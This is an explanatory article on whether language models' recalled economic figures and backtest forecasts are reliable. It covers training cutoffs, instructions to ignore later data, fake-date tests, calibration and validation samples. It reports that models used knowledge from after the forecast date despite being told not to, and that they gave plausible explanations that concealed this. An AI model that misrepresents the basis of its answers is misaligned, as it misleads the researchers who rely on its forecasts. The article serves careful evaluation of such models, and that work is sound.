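| Nasdaq Composite | 1.80% | 20.48% | 69% | 44% |

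Official unemployment rates have one decimal place, so an average miss of 0.03 points means that the model recalled most of them exactly. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled GDP much less accurately, so the result for one model and prompt doesn't carry over to others. The perfect score for the direction of GDP growth after the cutoff means little because it covers only six quarters.

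GPT-4o gave a precise closing value for the S&P 500 for 292 of 354 trading days after its training cutoff. Its answers were about 17% too low on average, and nearly all the error was in that direction. This could happen if the model repeated levels from around the end of its training data while the market rose.

A small error can also be misleading, because share indices usually move little in a day and a model can come close by repeating the previous day's value. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues included the previous two days' closing values in the prompt, the average error after the cutoff fell from 16.87% to 0.64%, but the model got the direction right only 54% of the time.

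A model that refuses to give a figure may give one if the prompt includes related figures. For companies in the smallest of five size groups, GPT-4o gave no share price in 36% of cases before the cutoff, but in only 3% when the prompt included the previous two months' prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take improvements like this as a sign that a plain question understates what the model has memorised. For small companies, though, the added prices may mainly have helped the model guess. With them, it got the direction right 74% of the time both before and after the cutoff, and it can't have memorised the later prices.

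### Telling a model to ignore later data

In a backtest, a researcher makes forecasts for past dates and compares them with what happened. Researchers who do this with a language model often tell it to ignore everything after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested such an instruction by telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asking it about GDP growth in the quarters from 2011 to September 2023. They put the instruction in the system prompt, the user's message, or both.

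| Place of the instruction | Refusals | Figures given | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| User's message only | 32 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Both | 38 | 13 | 0.59 |

The paper bases its conclusion that such instructions fail on the first row. The other rows are less clear-cut because the instruction stopped the model from giving most of the figures, although they were still in the model. A researcher who saw only the 38 refusals might have concluded that GPT-4o had no information about growth after 2010, but with a slightly different prompt it gave those growth rates to within 0.05 points on average.

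The 13 figures in the last row are no safer to treat as forecasts. Let $\theta$ be the model's actual parameters, $\theta_t$ the parameters it would have if training had stopped at date $t$, and $\delta$ the answer to a question $Q$. The researcher wants

$$\delta_{\theta_t}(Q) \quad\text{but observes}\quad \delta_{\theta}(Q, P)$$

where $P$ is the instruction to ignore later data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the observed answer doesn't determine the wanted one, whatever $P$ says. An accurate answer could come from skill or recall. A poor one could be a genuine forecast, or an imitation of what people believed at the time. Their proof assumes nothing about how the two sets of parameters are related, so a researcher who is willing to assume more can learn more, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

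Removing names and dates from the text does not reliably solve the problem either. GPT-4o could name the company in 66% of anonymised earnings calls by large firms and 31% of those by small firms.

A probe can also draw on information from after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took prompts that named only a series and a date and converted them into embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text). They found that a regression on these embeddings had some success in predicting inflation and unemployment. Part of that success may be interpolation, since unemployment changes slowly and a regression can learn from neighbouring dates. Still, using hidden-state estimates instead of stated answers would not make a backtest safe.

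### Fake-date tests

*Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), proposes a check that needs only prompts. One prompt says that today is 15 May 2005 and gives the latest US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation. It tells the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt gives the same figures and instruction but says that today is 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be similar.

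They ran this test for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with separate forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth. The models were Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, all open-weight. For each prompt they drew 100 forecasts and measured the largest gap between the two distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{fake}}(x)\right|$$

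Here $F(x)$ is the share of forecasts at or below $x$. If 80 of the 100 real-date forecasts put the interest rate at 0.5% or lower, but only 30 of the 100 fake-date forecasts do, $D$ is at least 0.5. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers shuffled the 200 forecasts between the two groups 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large. Testing 80 dates gives 80 chances of a lucky result, so they also applied a correction that in effect multiplies the smallest p-value by 80. After this correction, the highest p-value for any model and variable was 0.008, so all three models failed the test on all three variables.

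The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models made lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one, because they mostly treated the real-date figures as the start of a recession. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified the recovery from the pandemic, although the prompt had told them not to use any knowledge from after May 2018.

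The models' explanations often gave no sign of this. DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to justify predicting a recession in 2008 by citing the low interest rate and weak growth in the prompt, which sounds reasonable. But when the same figures were dated 2030, its explanations focused more on the risk of inflation.

In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff forward to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. All three models failed again, but context bias, as the paper calls it, is another possible cause here. A model's training data contains a lot about the economy up to 2008, including policy debates and bank news, but will contain much less about the months before a real forecast made some time after the model's release. The backtest could therefore look too good even if the model used nothing from the future. At least one reply did use later information. Qwen3's inflation forecast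 from August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

The tests compare forecasts with each other, not with outcomes, so they can't measure how much later knowledge improved accuracy. A model may also fail because it reacts to the date itself. To check this, the researchers set the cutoff at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Some forecasts changed, and Qwen3's GDP forecasts varied with the season, but the changes were usually much smaller than those between real and fake dates. A model could also pass despite using later knowledge, if it used that knowledge in the same way under both dates.

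### Whether confidence warns the user

A model's stated confidence would be a useful warning if it fell as errors grew. For GPT-4o before the cutoff, the correlation between confidence and the size of the error was -0.65 for Microsoft's share price but only -0.14 for the S&P 500. After the cutoff, when users most needed a warning, the correlation was 0.47 for unemployment and 0.70 for inflation, so the model tended to be more confident in its less accurate figures. Those last two correlations come from only 17 months of data.

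Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found a similar reversal in four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models 200 general questions, half with known answers and half about things such as invented people, fictional diseases and future events. When one correct answer and one fabricated answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 28–36% of the time.

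A measure based on the models' output probabilities did better. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and high when it spreads the probability over many:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log p_t$$

Ranking answers by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, separated correct answers from fabricated ones with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking the 10% that entropy flagged and withdrawing the fabrications raised this to 81.7%, compared with 79.2% for checking the longest answers. But when the models wrote citations, they were less uncertain about invented references than real ones.

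Entropy measures the model's output, not its hidden states. *Inside-Out* offers the closest evidence on hidden states. In that study, a probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Neither study covers economic statistics, and these scores may not carry over to them, because a county's arrears rate, unlike an invented disease, has a true value that the model can partly guess.

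A detailed explanation is not much of a safeguard either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models a graduate exam of 60 microeconomics problems. Each problem came with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, and with and without a request to explain the answer. Each model answered all 240 versions five times. The models got 58.7% right without the passage, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

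When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the share of final answers that followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have missed most of the extra errors. Asking again would not have revealed them either, because on average the answers were about as stable over the five attempts with the passage as without it.

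In a separate conversation, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10. The experiment did not measure confidence in an answer, despite the paper's title. The ratings were somewhat informative, since accuracy without the passage was 67% on the problems rated easiest and 38% on those rated hardest. But the passage lowered accuracy most on problems rated easy, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those rated hardest. Part of that difference arises because the models had never solved many of the hardest problems, so the passage could not lower their accuracy on those. The models also rated problems slightly easier with the passage than without it, but this could be chance ($p = 0.071$). Since the exam tests reasoning and not recall, it is better evidence about figures that a model works out than about those it remembers.

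### Conditions for using the figures in research

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) sets out what economists need before they can rely on a model's output. The requirement depends on whether they are using the model to predict an outcome or to measure something for a later analysis.

For prediction, they require no training leakage. Let $D_r$ be 1 if the researcher tests the model on document $r$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_r$ be the model's error on it. Let $q_r$ be the probability of the document's actual training status (in the training data or not), and $q_{r|D}$ the same probability once we know that the researcher selected it. The test result reflects the model's performance on the wider population only if

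$$E\left[\sum_r D_r\left(\frac{q_{r|D}}{q_r}-1\right)\ell_r\right] = 0$$

The term in round brackets is zero when the researcher's choice of a document is independent of whether the model trained on it. If the selected documents are more likely than others to be in the training data, and the model does better on documents it trained on, the test overstates the model's accuracy.

The safest way to ensure that a model hasn't already seen the test documents is to use an open-weight model and test it only on documents published after its weights. Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date doesn't ensure this. GPT-4o completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress word for word when given the first half of each, and it still completed 330 when researchers told it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction. It also predicted correctly whether a bill would pass the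 House 91.2% of the time, but that is weaker evidence of memory because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6%.

A random sample from a fixed collection also meets the condition, but only for conclusions about that collection. Someone who wants the 2019 arrears rate for every US county can fairly test a model on a random sample of counties, even if the model has memorised some of the rates, because memory is useful for that purpose. The same test can't show how well it would forecast next year's rates.

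For estimation, Ludwig and colleagues require a validation sample, a random subset of cases for which the researcher collects the true values. They have in mind models that label text, such as classifying news as good or bad for a company, but the algebra also works for county figures. Suppose a researcher uses stated arrears rates to study how arrears vary with income. The slope in that regression is

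$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda$$

where $\beta^*$ is the true slope and $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing the model's errors on income. The researcher can estimate $\lambda$ in the validation sample and subtract it. If the stated rates fall by 0.5 points for each extra \$10,000 of income, and the errors fall by 0.2 points, the corrected slope is -0.3.

A validation sample is still needed when average accuracy is high, because even small errors can bias the slope if they are related to income. Results may also depend on the prompt. When Ludwig and colleagues labelled the same kind of news headlines with five models and nine prompts, the estimated link between good news and share returns changed in size and sometimes in sign. A validation sample corrects each estimate towards the same true slope.

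The correction relies on the validation cases being typical, and the counties with a recorded arrears rate may not be.

### Web search and closed models

With web search, a model can look up a published figure instead of recalling it. The user should still open the source and check the figure's place, date and unit. For series such as GDP, the user should also check whether the figure is a first release or a revision. Search can't find a figure that nobody has published, but it can find related facts for an estimate.

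In a backtest, search can also expose the model to later knowledge. Even if the user limits it to pages from before 2009, the search engine may rank pages higher because later events made them important. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that search could give a model some of the current context it lacks after its release, but they warn that this context may stay incomplete and that careless use of search can add new biases.

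Users of a closed model can't confirm what it was trained on, but they can test its answers on figures they know, reword a question after a refusal, and run the fake-date tests. If the company provides token probabilities, they can also calculate entropy. They should record the model version and the date, since Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o's replies to the same prompt changed from month to month without any announced update.

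### What to do in four common cases

Looking up a common published figure, such as national unemployment or the population of a large county, is better than asking a model. When that isn't practical, the model's stated answer is a reasonable first guess. A probe may well do worse, because the model can recall many of these figures exactly. It helps to check a few answers against the official table, including some for smaller places. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the figure, and a completion prompt may still produce it.

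Stated answers tend to be worst for rare published figures, such as the number of businesses per 100,000 people in a county, so these figures need more care. The official source is again the best choice. If it covers only some of the places, a reader can set aside a random sample of the known values and compare the model's answers with them. The reader can also check whether the model repeats the same few values across many places, and whether its answers beat the mean baseline. If the answers don't beat it, the reader can use the other known values to train a probe on an open model, or a regression on features that a closed model names, and score it on the values set aside. Neither method is worth using unless it also beats a regression on ordinary public data.

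When nobody has published the figure, the user can't check the model's answer directly, and the model's confidence can't serve as a margin of error. The user can collect a random sample, even a small one, to combine with the model's estimate and get a rough idea of its error. For a local figure, a published total for the larger area can reveal whether the model's estimates are too high or too low overall. If neither check is possible, the user can try the same method on a similar published statistic. This test may overstate the method's accuracy on unpublished figures, because the model may have recalled some of the published values.

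A historical backtest should use an open-weight model and test it only on outcomes from after the release of its weights. Before running a backtest on earlier dates, researchers should ask the model for the outcomes directly and try the fake-date tests. Accurate recall or a failed test is a good reason to abandon the backtest, but poor recall and a passed test don't make it safe.

The later period also has to be long enough to give a useful result by itself. If a model guesses on 17 monthly forecasts of whether inflation will rise or fall, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/17}$, or about 12 percentage points, so it could easily score anywhere between about 26% and 74%. A researcher with so few forecasts can't tell how well the model predicts, however accurate it looks on earlier years. Models trained only on text from before a given date allow longer tests, but those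 available so far are much smaller than current models, so their results may not apply to the model the researcher wants to use.
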